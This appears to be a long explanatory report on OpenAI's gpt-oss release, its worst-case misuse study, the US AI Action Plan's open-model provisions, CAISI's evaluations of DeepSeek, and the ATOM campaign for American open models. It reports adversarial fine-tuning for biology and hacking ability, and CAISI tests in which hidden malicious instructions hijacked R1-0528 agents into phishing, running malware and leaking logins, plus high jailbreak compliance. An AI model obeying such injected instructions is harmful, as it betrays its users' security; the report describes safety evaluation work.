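OpenAI did not release the training data, the training code or most details of the method, so gpt-oss is open-weight but not fully open. OpenAI also published only the finished models, although researchers often prefer to start from a base model like DeepSeek's V3-Base.

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that OpenAI had deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known components so that it could release a useful model without exposing the techniques behind its best closed ones. The model card supports him on the architecture, which uses, for example, a standard component to choose experts for each token. However, OpenAI said it had trained gpt-oss using techniques from o3 and other frontier systems. Those techniques shaped the published weights, but people who download the weights can't work out the techniques from them.

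Naveen Rao, then a vice president at the data company Databricks, had predicted this kind of compromise in April. He told Goldman that OpenAI could not afford an open model that competed with its paid ones, so it would release something big, "but not too big".

### The worst-case study

Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is little guide to what people could do with a model after altering it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and kept both private. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model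 but not build a comparable one from scratch.

OpenAI measured the results against its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the framework's "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 below High, so a version of gpt-oss weaker than o3 would presumably be below it too. In July, OpenAI had started treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

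The biology version scored below o3 on every internal test except one, where it led by one point. It beat the human experts' score of about 20% on long written questions about biological threats. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, it passed the 63% threshold for a strong individual expert but not the 80% that experts' most common answers scored. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where no model in the comparison reached the median expert's 42% on published procedures or the 36.4% threshold for a strong expert on unpublished ones.

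SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528.

The hacking version hardly improved on the original. It scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges from hacking competitions. The researchers also built five simulated computer networks, and no model broke into any of them without help. They concluded from the failures that gpt-oss mostly lacked general skills rather than security knowledge, because it managed time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches.

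The study also cast doubt on one of OpenAI's precautions. Before training, the company had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half to try to limit the model's dangerous knowledge. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that cut. Wallace and colleagues saw a possible benefit in this, since an attacker who restored the missing data might not gain much either.

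### Rivals' models as the baseline

OpenAI also asked NTIA's question about marginal risk: would gpt-oss significantly raise the biological capabilities available from open models? To answer it, OpenAI ran its biology tests on other companies' open-weight models.

OpenAI at first mainly used R1-0528 as its baseline. SecureBio compared the altered gpt-oss with that model and found that gpt-oss generally did better. OpenAI added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out during the assessment. It concluded that these two had advanced far enough that gpt-oss-120b would not significantly move the state of the art. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level.

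Two Chinese releases in July made OpenAI's own release easier to justify. If the company had launched in mid-July as planned, Kimi K2 would have been only days old and Qwen3 Thinking would not have been out. OpenAI might still have released gpt-oss without them, since the model stayed below the High threshold regardless of what rivals had published, and Wallace and colleagues said only that their findings contributed to the decision.

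The comparison could have overstated or understated the risk that gpt-oss added. OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the extra training it gave gpt-oss, and it ran most of them without a web browser, so it probably underestimated the worst that people could do with them. But test scores don't measure how easy a model is to use. An attacker can run gpt-oss-120b on a single chip, whereas Kimi K2 needs a large server, so gpt-oss could add more risk from attackers with little money than the scores suggest. The researchers listed ease of fine-tuning and running a model among the factors they had left out.

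They also warned that a series of small steps could bring open models to the High threshold or beyond, so developers should consider absolute risk as well. The High threshold partly addresses this problem, which NTIA had left open, because a rival's release does not by itself move the threshold. But a rival's release can affect what OpenAI does once a model crosses it. In April 2025 OpenAI had revised the framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to disclose publicly that it was relaxing its safeguards.

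### What the outside reviewers criticised

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, METR (an AI testing organisation) and Daniel Kang (a computer scientist at the University of Illinois). They read an early draft and some unpublished details of the data and methods, and questioned the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent.

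OpenAI changed the study substantially in response to some of the reviewers' criticism. Its test of whether models could correct laboratory procedures used published procedures, which a model might have seen in training. OpenAI therefore added the test with unpublished procedures, which scientists with doctorates had written from their own work. It also replaced an outdated virology test, gave the model more practice at correcting procedures, and stated its assumptions about attackers' skills and budgets more clearly.

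OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to use the best of several attempts by the model on every test, rather than only some. OpenAI expected little gain from this. Another was to further compare how open and closed models handled refusals, which OpenAI thought would reveal little because closed models rarely refused the test questions.

The third matters most for the verdict. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to stop using the test on published procedures to decide whether a model was High, because it covered real laboratory problems poorly. OpenAI kept the test as a required part of the assessment, saying it provided a unique safety signal. This made a High rating less likely, since no model had reached expert level on that test. But dropping it might not have changed the outcome, because gpt-oss also fell short of the experts on the new test.

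The outside reviewers examined only how OpenAI estimated the danger, and OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group then decided that the model was below the High threshold.

### Competing explanations for the release

In August, about two weeks after the launch, Altman gave the most direct evidence that Chinese competition had influenced the release. He told CNBC that if OpenAI had not released an open model, the world would mostly have built on Chinese ones. He said this was not the only factor, but it had "loomed large". At the launch, he had said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values".

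Altman had reasons to give this account, which presented a commercial decision as a service to the country when OpenAI wanted help from Washington. But it fits the sequence of events. He made his "wrong side of history" remark eleven days after R1 appeared and announced an open model two months later. He was also talking about Chinese open models in general, which by August included Qwen3 and Kimi K2, so his answer does not show how much R1 alone mattered.

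OpenAI's other public explanation was customer demand. At the launch briefing, it described gpt-oss as a proactive effort to give users what they wanted. Its closed models could not serve a bank that kept customer data on its own systems, or a factory that wanted AI in machines with no internet connection. Early partners included AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake, and some of the work involved running gpt-oss on the customer's premises. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, also expected an open model to help sell OpenAI's paid services, because OpenAI could then handle a client's whole project without using another company's model.

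This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from competition. Companies had wanted to keep their data in-house for years, and OpenAI had not given them a model to run there. But in 2025 they could download a strong reasoning model from another developer, so OpenAI could no longer ignore this demand without risking losing it to a competitor.

Rao doubted that OpenAI was mainly reacting to DeepSeek. He argued that value was moving from models to the products and systems built around them. If so, a company with a popular product could give away a mid-range model with little harm to its business and gain influence among developers. He thought OpenAI would otherwise lose goodwill and the benefit of outsiders' improvements. He saw Meta as the rival OpenAI had to compete with for influence among developers, and Altman's joke about the Llama licence suggests that he had Meta in mind too. OpenAI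 released a model near o4-mini's level two days before GPT-5, which supports Rao's view that it would protect its best products. His argument explains why OpenAI could release gpt-oss without much harm to its business, but it explains less well why the company did so in 2025.

The dispute over OpenAI's founding mission may also have contributed to the release, but there is less evidence for this than for the other causes. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had been suing the company since 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its promise to develop AI openly and for the benefit of humanity. Critics often pointed to the contrast between the company's name and its closed models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, connected the release to the mission, saying that open and closed models together would help ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone. But OpenAI had faced criticism for its closed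 models since GPT-3, and releasing two open models could not settle a lawsuit about its structure and its founders' promises.

Competition from open models, mostly Chinese ones, best explains why OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025. Customers' needs help explain why it made the models small enough for customers to run on their own hardware, and its wish to protect its paid products explains why it limited the models' capability to o4-mini's level.

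### No stronger open model by late 2026

OpenAI has extended gpt-oss but does not appear to have released a better open-weight language model since. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the same two models fine-tuned to check text against a written content policy. OpenAI's release listing for 9 July to 4 November 2026 includes GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and several smaller GPT-6 models, all closed. In 2026 a user of its developer forum was still asking for a new gpt-oss distilled from GPT-5.5 (*Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*).

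OpenAI has continued to defend open weights in principle, with some hesitation. In July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a much stronger model than K2, and said it would publish the weights. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape" (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Also that July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter in defence of open weights. OpenAI's name was missing at first (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*), but the company later added it (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*).

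Kimi K3 raised the baseline that OpenAI had used to assess the marginal risk of gpt-oss. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could have justified releasing a considerably stronger open model than it had in 2025, as long as the model stayed below the High capability threshold. But its frontier models had also become more dangerous, and a stronger open model would have competed with products it was still selling.

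## The open-model provisions of the US AI Action Plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, thirteen days before OpenAI released gpt-oss, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan set out what the Trump administration wanted federal agencies to do about AI, from power lines to job training. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in it. Five of them come under the heading "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". OpenAI had announced its open-weight model in March, so the plan did not prompt gpt-oss.

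A plan like this has no legal force of its own. Agencies carry it out with the powers and budgets they already have, unless Congress gives them more.

### From the January order to the final text

Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025, three days after DeepSeek released R1 and four days before Nvidia's record loss. His executive order gave his advisers 180 days and did not mention open models. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the work and received more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP, as the main staff drafter. (Ball later joined OpenAI, where he warned against a world dominated by open-weight models.)

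The AI companies asked for different things. OpenAI, in its March submission, wanted help for open American models abroad and possible limits on Chinese ones. Meta also argued for open models and against export controls on them. Anthropic concentrated on security, asking for tighter controls on chip exports and a government body able to test American and foreign models. It cited R1's answers to questions about biological weapons. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) noted that the Open Source Initiative, Mozilla and the Information Technology Industry Council had also wanted more federal emphasis on open systems. The final plan had something for most of these groups, so it is hard to trace the open-model section to any one of them.

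### Why the White House wanted open models

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the plan's section on open models, which opens with the reasons for encouraging them. Startups can adapt an open model without depending on a closed model's provider. Many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to a closed model's provider. Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments. Open models could also become global standards in some areas of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value". The White House therefore wanted the country to have "leading open models founded on American values".

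Only the geostrategic argument depends on who makes the model. A startup or a hospital can get the other benefits by running R1 on its own servers. Researchers who need training data can't get it from R1 or gpt-oss.

The White House wrote that whether to release a model openly was "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government should create "a supportive environment" for open models. In 2024 NTIA had also advised against restricting open models, but it wanted officials to watch for risks and act if models crossed set thresholds. The 2025 section does not discuss risk or set any thresholds.

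The statement was not binding, even on the administration, which in 2026 turned to rules for testing models before release. In July 2026, Whitford and Dress judged in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had "veered from that policy document".

### The five recommended actions

| Action | Agency named | Money or law behind it in July 2025 |
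|---|---|---|
| Improve the financial market for computing power | NIST, OSTP and the National Science Foundation (NSF), with industry | None |
| Give researchers more access to companies' computing, models, data and software | None directly, but NSF runs the programme | NSF's existing budget and companies' contributions |
| Prepare a permanent operation for that programme | None directly, but again NSF's programme | NSF's existing budget |
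| Publish a new national plan for AI research | OSTP | A 2020 law requires regular updates |
| Bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models | NTIA | None |

In its most unusual proposal, the White House wanted computing power to trade more like oil or grain, on spot and forward markets. Developers who need many chips often have to sign a long contract with a big cloud company, which most academics and many startups cannot afford. On a spot market, buyers pay the going price for immediate use, and on a forward market they agree now on a price for later delivery. A short, large job like DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would suit these markets. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to work on the proposal with OSTP, NSF and industry.

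Through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the National Science Foundation connects researchers with computing time, data and models that agencies and companies supply. NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and was due to expire in January 2026, as GovExec (2026) reported. The plan called for companies to share more models through NAIRR but did not require the models to be open, so free access to a closed model would count.

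The five actions do not include paying anyone to train an open model or asking federal agencies to use one, although the White House had just argued that open models suit governments with sensitive data. FedScoop pointed out the lack of any request to agencies. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, had told the publication in 2023 that federal purchasing could give open technology the market it lacked. Whitney McNamara of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies thought the plan was the wrong place to tell agencies to use open models, since closed software is often the right choice. Elsewhere, the plan did call for a purchasing system that would let agencies choose among several models and customise them. Open weights make customising easier, but the plan gave them no preference.

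### How much of this was a response to DeepSeek

The open-model section mentions neither DeepSeek nor China, and most of its proposals have roots older than R1. NAIRR had been running for a year when R1 appeared. In early 2024, the Department of Commerce's *NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models* named small companies, researchers and nonprofits as potential beneficiaries of open weights. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* noted that the plan gave NTIA the job of promoting open models to small businesses. Work on the research plan was also under way by April 2025, when NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked the public how to rewrite the previous version. The geostrategic argument also resembles NTIA's point in 2024 that foreign adoption of American open models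 would benefit the United States.

R1 more plausibly influenced the section's emphasis. NTIA under Biden had only advised against restricting open models for the time being, whereas the White House under Trump wanted the government to actively promote them. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from American know-how. It also reported that American startups' use of DeepSeek's model had disturbed officials. In VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority*, Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue interpreted the provision as part of the race with China.

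However, Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so comparing federal policy before and after that date cannot separate the model's effect from that of a new administration that already disliked AI regulation. Vice President JD Vance had spoken in favor of open-source AI as a senator in 2024. R1 probably made open models more prominent in the plan, because it gave officials a concrete example of American companies building on a Chinese model. Its effect on the five actions is much harder to find, since they would have made about as much sense in 2024.

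### The plan's security provisions

The White House wanted American open models to spread and worried about the spread of Chinese ones. Just before the plan's open-model section, it told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, to evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish results as appropriate. Later in the plan, it asked CAISI to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems and to track the adoption of foreign AI. It also wanted to keep foreign adversaries' information technology, including software, out of American AI infrastructure. It is unclear from the plan whether a downloaded Chinese model would count as such technology.

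Another of the plan's aims, "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment", conflicts more directly with open weights. It appears in the chapter on foreign policy. A Chinese laboratory can download an American open model as easily as an American startup can, as DeepSeek had done with Meta's Llama. The plan's proposed new export controls cover chips and chipmaking equipment, and do not resolve this conflict.

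The White House asked CAISI to work with developers to test frontier systems for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It expected adversaries to soon have models with the same risks as American frontier models. NTIA had reasoned similarly in 2024. But the plan does not specify what officials should do if an American company wants to publish a model that shows dangerous abilities in these tests.

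One of the plan's more useful provisions for a world with open weights would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence, with real enforcement. These checks work whichever AI model the customer has used, and fine-tuning a model can't remove them. The Wilson Center found that a 2024 screening framework still applied to federally funded life science, but by 27 August 2026 it could find neither a government-wide replacement with the enforcement the plan had requested nor the promised system for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. It acknowledged that some of this work might not be public.

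### CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it compared DeepSeek's R1, the May update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI had built some of the benchmarks with universities and other agencies, and kept them private so that developers could not train on them.

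Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the result as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That was a fair description of the closed models. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. The comparison between open-weight models was less flattering. CAISI later gave these scores in a follow-up that added Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model Moonshot released in November:

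| Test | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | R1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 16.7% | 40.0% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6% | 42.2% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 50.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 63.0% | 42.6% | 54.8% | 25.4% | 56.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9% | 71.2% | 79.3% | 72.6% | 83.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8% | 85.5% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
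| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9% | 72.9% | 77.6% | 58.3% | 84.3% |

Two months after the White House called for leading American open models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on four of the six tests run by the government's CAISI, trailing only on the two hacking tests. CAISI's scores for gpt-oss are well below those OpenAI published for the larger model (OpenAI reported 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, for example), perhaps because CAISI had it reason for less time or gave it different tools.

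CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the model as GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini is closed, so the saving doesn't help businesses that have to keep their data in-house. Meeting the needs of such businesses was one of the White House's reasons for wanting open models.

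The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. It hid malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

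The hijacking result matters most to companies that use a model in their products. The jailbreak figures are less informative about criminals who download a model, because people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. CAISI acknowledged this in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

People were adopting Chinese models despite their poor security. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and credited R1 with driving wider adoption of Chinese AI. Downloads started from a low level, but this is still the finding that best supports the White House's concern about who would set global standards.

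CAISI has kept testing models, and in 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American ones. V4 Pro solved 32% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but was close behind on science (90% against 96% on GPQA). The eight-month estimate is a rough version of the comparison between open and closed models that NTIA had recommended, since the strongest American models were closed and the strongest Chinese ones mostly open. Hansen reported that NIST also looked for companies that could quickly host newly released open-weight models for such tests. The Wilson Center could not tell from public records whether any agency used the results in its purchasing or other decisions.

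### The five actions by late 2026

In August 2026, the Wilson Center found no spot or forward market for computing power that the federal government had created. That month, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements on new ways to finance AI infrastructure, but these would treat chips and data centres as an investment and would not necessarily help a university that wants to rent 500 chips for a week.

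Of the plan's open-model provisions, NAIRR has done best. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre under the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. The centre will run the programme's website, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, and train users. By then the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners. The award is worth $35 million over five years, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). That $7 million a year pays for running the service, but agencies and companies still have to supply the computing. The arrangement fits the plan's goal of a "lean and sustainable" operation but does not guarantee anyone enough chips to train a large open model.

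The national AI research plan is overdue. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires an update at least every three years, and the last one came out in May 2023 (Akin Gump, *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, 2023), so the next was due by May 2026. OSTP had not published it by August 2026 and does not appear to have done so since. A White House memo (2025) put AI first among research budget priorities, but such a memo covers a single budget year and all of science.

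The effort to help small businesses seems to have lapsed. NTIA has cited the Action Plan in other work, such as its *Innovation Fund AI RAN Listening Session* (2026), which was about AI in mobile phone networks. But there is no public sign that NTIA has brought anyone together to discuss open models for small businesses, although this was probably the cheapest of the five actions to carry out.

The rest of the plan had mixed results too. Of all 103 recommendations, the Wilson Center counted seven as complete, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. It found that agencies did best when they only had to issue a document. The two slowest open-model actions do not fit that pattern, since one needed only a report and the other a meeting. They seem to have been neglected more because they were a low priority than because they were difficult. GovCIO's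 *One Year Later* listed the plan's most significant programmes, including a military chatbot service and a scheme to export American AI, and none of them came from the open-model section.

### The grant to the Allen Institute for AI

The largest sum that officials have linked to the open-model policy was not part of the five actions. On 14 August 2025, NSF announced $75 million for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Nvidia added $77 million. The money supports Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, a project to build models trained on scientific data and literature for researchers to use. Teams at four universities are also taking part. In NSF's announcement, OSTP director Michael Kratsios said the partnership "puts the Action Plan to work".

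The plan can hardly have caused the grant, which came only three weeks later. NSF funded it through an existing programme for mid-sized research infrastructure, which takes far longer than three weeks to choose a project. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page gives the award number as 2413244. NSF numbers usually begin with the fiscal year of the application, so Ai2 probably applied by September 2024, before R1 and Trump's election. R1 could still have influenced the final amounts from NSF and Nvidia, but there is no direct evidence of this.

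Nvidia had a commercial reason to contribute because people who train and run open models need chips. The combined $152 million is many times what the chip time for gpt-oss-120b's final training run would have cost, but it has to cover staff, research and several families of models.

Ai2 has since released a steady series of mostly small models, including the Olmo 3 language models in November 2025, Molmo 2 for images and video in December, and a 7-billion-weight model with a new design in March 2026. Ai2 published the training data and code for Molmo 2 along with its weights, so researchers can study how the training produced the model. It began another week of fully open releases on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down during the year, but the institute is still attracting money for open work. Google gave it about $5 million in November to develop an open-source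 climate model (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

### The critical-technology list of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the White House published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which a 2022 law requires. An appendix updates the government's list of technologies critical to national security. One of the main areas, AI and autonomy, has 12 subfields. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI is not among them, and that the 24-page document mentions neither open weights nor open-source software.

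The omission of open weights from the list is weak evidence that the administration had changed its mind. The White House called the subfields illustrations that were "not meant to be comprehensive". Most of them are technical capabilities, such as robotics and planning, whereas open weights are a way of distributing a model. The previous list, from 2024, did not include open weights either. An open-weight project can still qualify for support as AI research, and the administration sets its research budget priorities in a separate memo.

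The omission is more significant because the White House had argued in the Action Plan, in July 2025, that open models mattered for the country's position in the world. Thirteen months later, its strategy on technological competition with foreign powers covered technical standards, cooperation with allies and the theft of American technology, but left out open models.

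## Calls for American open-model programs

The Action Plan's open-model section offered nobody money to train an open model, and people outside government have called for more.

An opinion piece in The Hill warned that China might be sharing its models to make the world depend on Chinese talent, capital and industry. On that view, American officials who wanted a "Manhattan Project" for the most advanced AI were worrying about the wrong threat. QOSHE's *China's AI Heist* (2026) reported that by May 2026 open-weight models were moving from data centres onto laptops and phones.

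### The American DeepSeek Project

Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), launched a plan for an American alternative to DeepSeek on 4 July 2025, according to *Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models* (Price, 2025). His post in the Interconnects newsletter, *The American DeepSeek Project*, called for a fully open model about the size of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 within two years, published with its training data, code, logs and a record of the decisions behind it. He estimated the cost at $100 million to $500 million, most of it for computing. That is roughly 18 to 90 times the cost of the chip time for V3's final training run, because most of the expense of a new model comes from the experiments before the final run.

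The goal was less ambitious than the name suggests. Lambert wanted fully open models in 2027 that could do what the leading models did in 2025, and he did not expect the best models of 2027 to be fully open. The best fully open models of mid-2025 were only catching up with the original GPT-4, which was more than two years old, so he was proposing to keep the lag from growing.

He hoped to build the model at Ai2 but said the institute could not do it alone. (The $152 million that the National Science Foundation and Nvidia gave Ai2 six weeks later falls within his range, though it has to pay for several families of models.)

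Lambert argued against simply using R1. He said nobody could ever prove that a Chinese model would not plant vulnerabilities in the code it wrote, though he thought such sabotage very unlikely in the near future. He also expected Chinese developers to cooperate less with American courts, and their models to drift towards software that competes with American companies' products. Fine-tuning R1, as Perplexity had done to make R1 1776, would not fix any of these problems.

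He discussed misuse only briefly. He accepted that society needed new ways to limit it but did not want companies alone to decide. He thought the only lasting protection was to design other systems on the assumption that capable AI would be everywhere. He set no test the model would have to pass before release.

### ATOM and its 10,000 chips

A month later Lambert renamed the plan American Truly Open Models (ATOM) and argued for it at greater length in *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published on Interconnects on 4 August, the day before OpenAI released gpt-oss. He wrote that China had at least five laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one. He recommended that the United States maintain at least one laboratory devoted to open models, with more than 10,000 leading chips. The ATOM Project's website later changed "at least one lab" to "multiple labs", which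 matched the essay's existing call for several clusters of that size.

Slashdot relayed his estimate that access to 10,000 such chips would cost at least $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, $100 million would rent 10,000 chips for about seven months. A full year would cost about $175 million, so three laboratories would need more than $500 million a year, excluding salaries.

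A cluster that large could repeat V3's final training run in about 12 days. Lambert wanted to use the remaining time to test ideas and train a family of models, from some small enough for a phone to some with 200 to 600 billion weights or more. He opposed spreading the money thinly because a laboratory with 1,000 chips would need almost four months for the same run, with no capacity left for experiments. He thought the National AI Research Resource was useful but could not produce a leading model, because it divides computing among many projects. He wanted teams of fifty to a few hundred people, money from companies, philanthropies and government, and results within 6 to 12 months.

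Much of the case rests on the claim that research follows whichever models are open. Researchers outside the big companies need a model's weights to study its internals or retrain it, so they pick the strongest open model. They then build tools and write papers based on that model, and their students gain experience with it. Lambert's best example was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method R1 had made famous. By mid-2025 researchers were doing most of this work on Alibaba's Qwen models.

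That is good evidence that researchers choose models whose weights are available, but weaker evidence that the country that supplied the weights benefits. When an American student tests an idea on Qwen and publishes the result, OpenAI can read it as soon as Alibaba can. DeepSeek's paper on R1 spread the same way. Researchers who work on Qwen lack its training data, so they often cannot tell whether a technique taught the model something new or brought out something it had already seen. An American open-weight model released without its data would have the same problem, so this part of the case supports fully open models in particular. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, made a similar appeal in August 2026.

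The signatories include the heads of Hugging Face, Ai2 and the startup Prime Intellect, as well as a research director at Nvidia, whose organisations would gain from such spending. They also include Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, and academics such as Christopher Manning and Percy Liang of Stanford.

Lambert had compared Meta to a lone runner racing five Chinese ones. In November 2025 the project added a list of American developers to its site and concluded that the United States and China each had about 20 laboratories releasing good models. The American laboratories mostly published smaller models, often under stricter licences. The shortage was therefore of large, permissively licensed models, which supports concentrated funding better than a shortage of laboratories would have.

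### Downloads, derived models and use

Lambert and Brand (2026) published the data behind the campaign in *The ATOM Report*. They tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, excluding image generators and other specialised systems, and assigned each model to a region by its developer's headquarters. For the period up to July 2025, they used monthly download figures that Hugging Face supplied for six large developers, and removed abnormal spikes. After that, they recorded every tracked model's download total each day.

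| Developer's region | Downloads to March 2025 | Downloads to March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

China passed the United States in late July 2025, at about the time the White House published its Action Plan.

Lambert and Brand also counted derived models, which are fine-tuned versions that other people uploaded with a label naming the original. They excluded models with five or fewer downloads and copies that had only been repackaged for home computers. Chinese models were the starting point for 10% of new derived models in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. To measure use, they looked at OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many different models. Chinese models' share of the text processed by open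 models on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months ending in January 2026.

R1 accounts for less of this than its fame suggests. Qwen had 942 million downloads, about four-fifths of the Chinese total, while R1 had fewer than 25 million by May 2026. Chinese open models had also overtaken American ones in Arena's user rankings in December 2024 because of V3, a month before R1 appeared. DeepSeek mattered more in actual use, with V3 and R1 together handling up to three-quarters of the open-model text on OpenRouter in June 2025.

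Raw totals favour small models, which are cheap to run, so Lambert and Brand devised a relative adoption metric (RAM). For a model m in size class b, t days after its release,

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t),

where D is the model's downloads so far and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest figure that leading models of similar size had reached at the same age. A score above 1 puts a model on course to be among the ten most downloaded of its size, as Lambert explained in Interconnects' *What I've been building*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after 180 days. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout.

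Those American scores are slightly inflated because few popular models fall in the same size class (100 to 250 billion parameters). By May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, and the runner-up, an old Mistral model, had 6.1 million. Even so, the scores show that developers will adopt a good American open model when one exists, and the case for ATOM depends on this.

Download counts are a poor measure of use in other ways too. A bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from that copy adds one to the count, while a test script that downloads a small model every time it runs can add thousands. The count also misses use of the copies that cloud companies keep, and downloads by people in China from a rival site, ModelScope. Three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, the kind whose counts automated scripts inflate. Six small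 Qwen3 models were downloaded about as often in February 2026 as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined.

Lambert and Brand replied that all their measures point the same way, and the OpenRouter figures make it hard to dismiss the Chinese lead as a product of automated scripts. But OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most-used open models each month, and its customers shop around among models, so they may differ from users such as hospitals or ministries. None of the measures shows what users were doing with a model or how much they would lose if it disappeared.

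### Hedlin's purchase commitment

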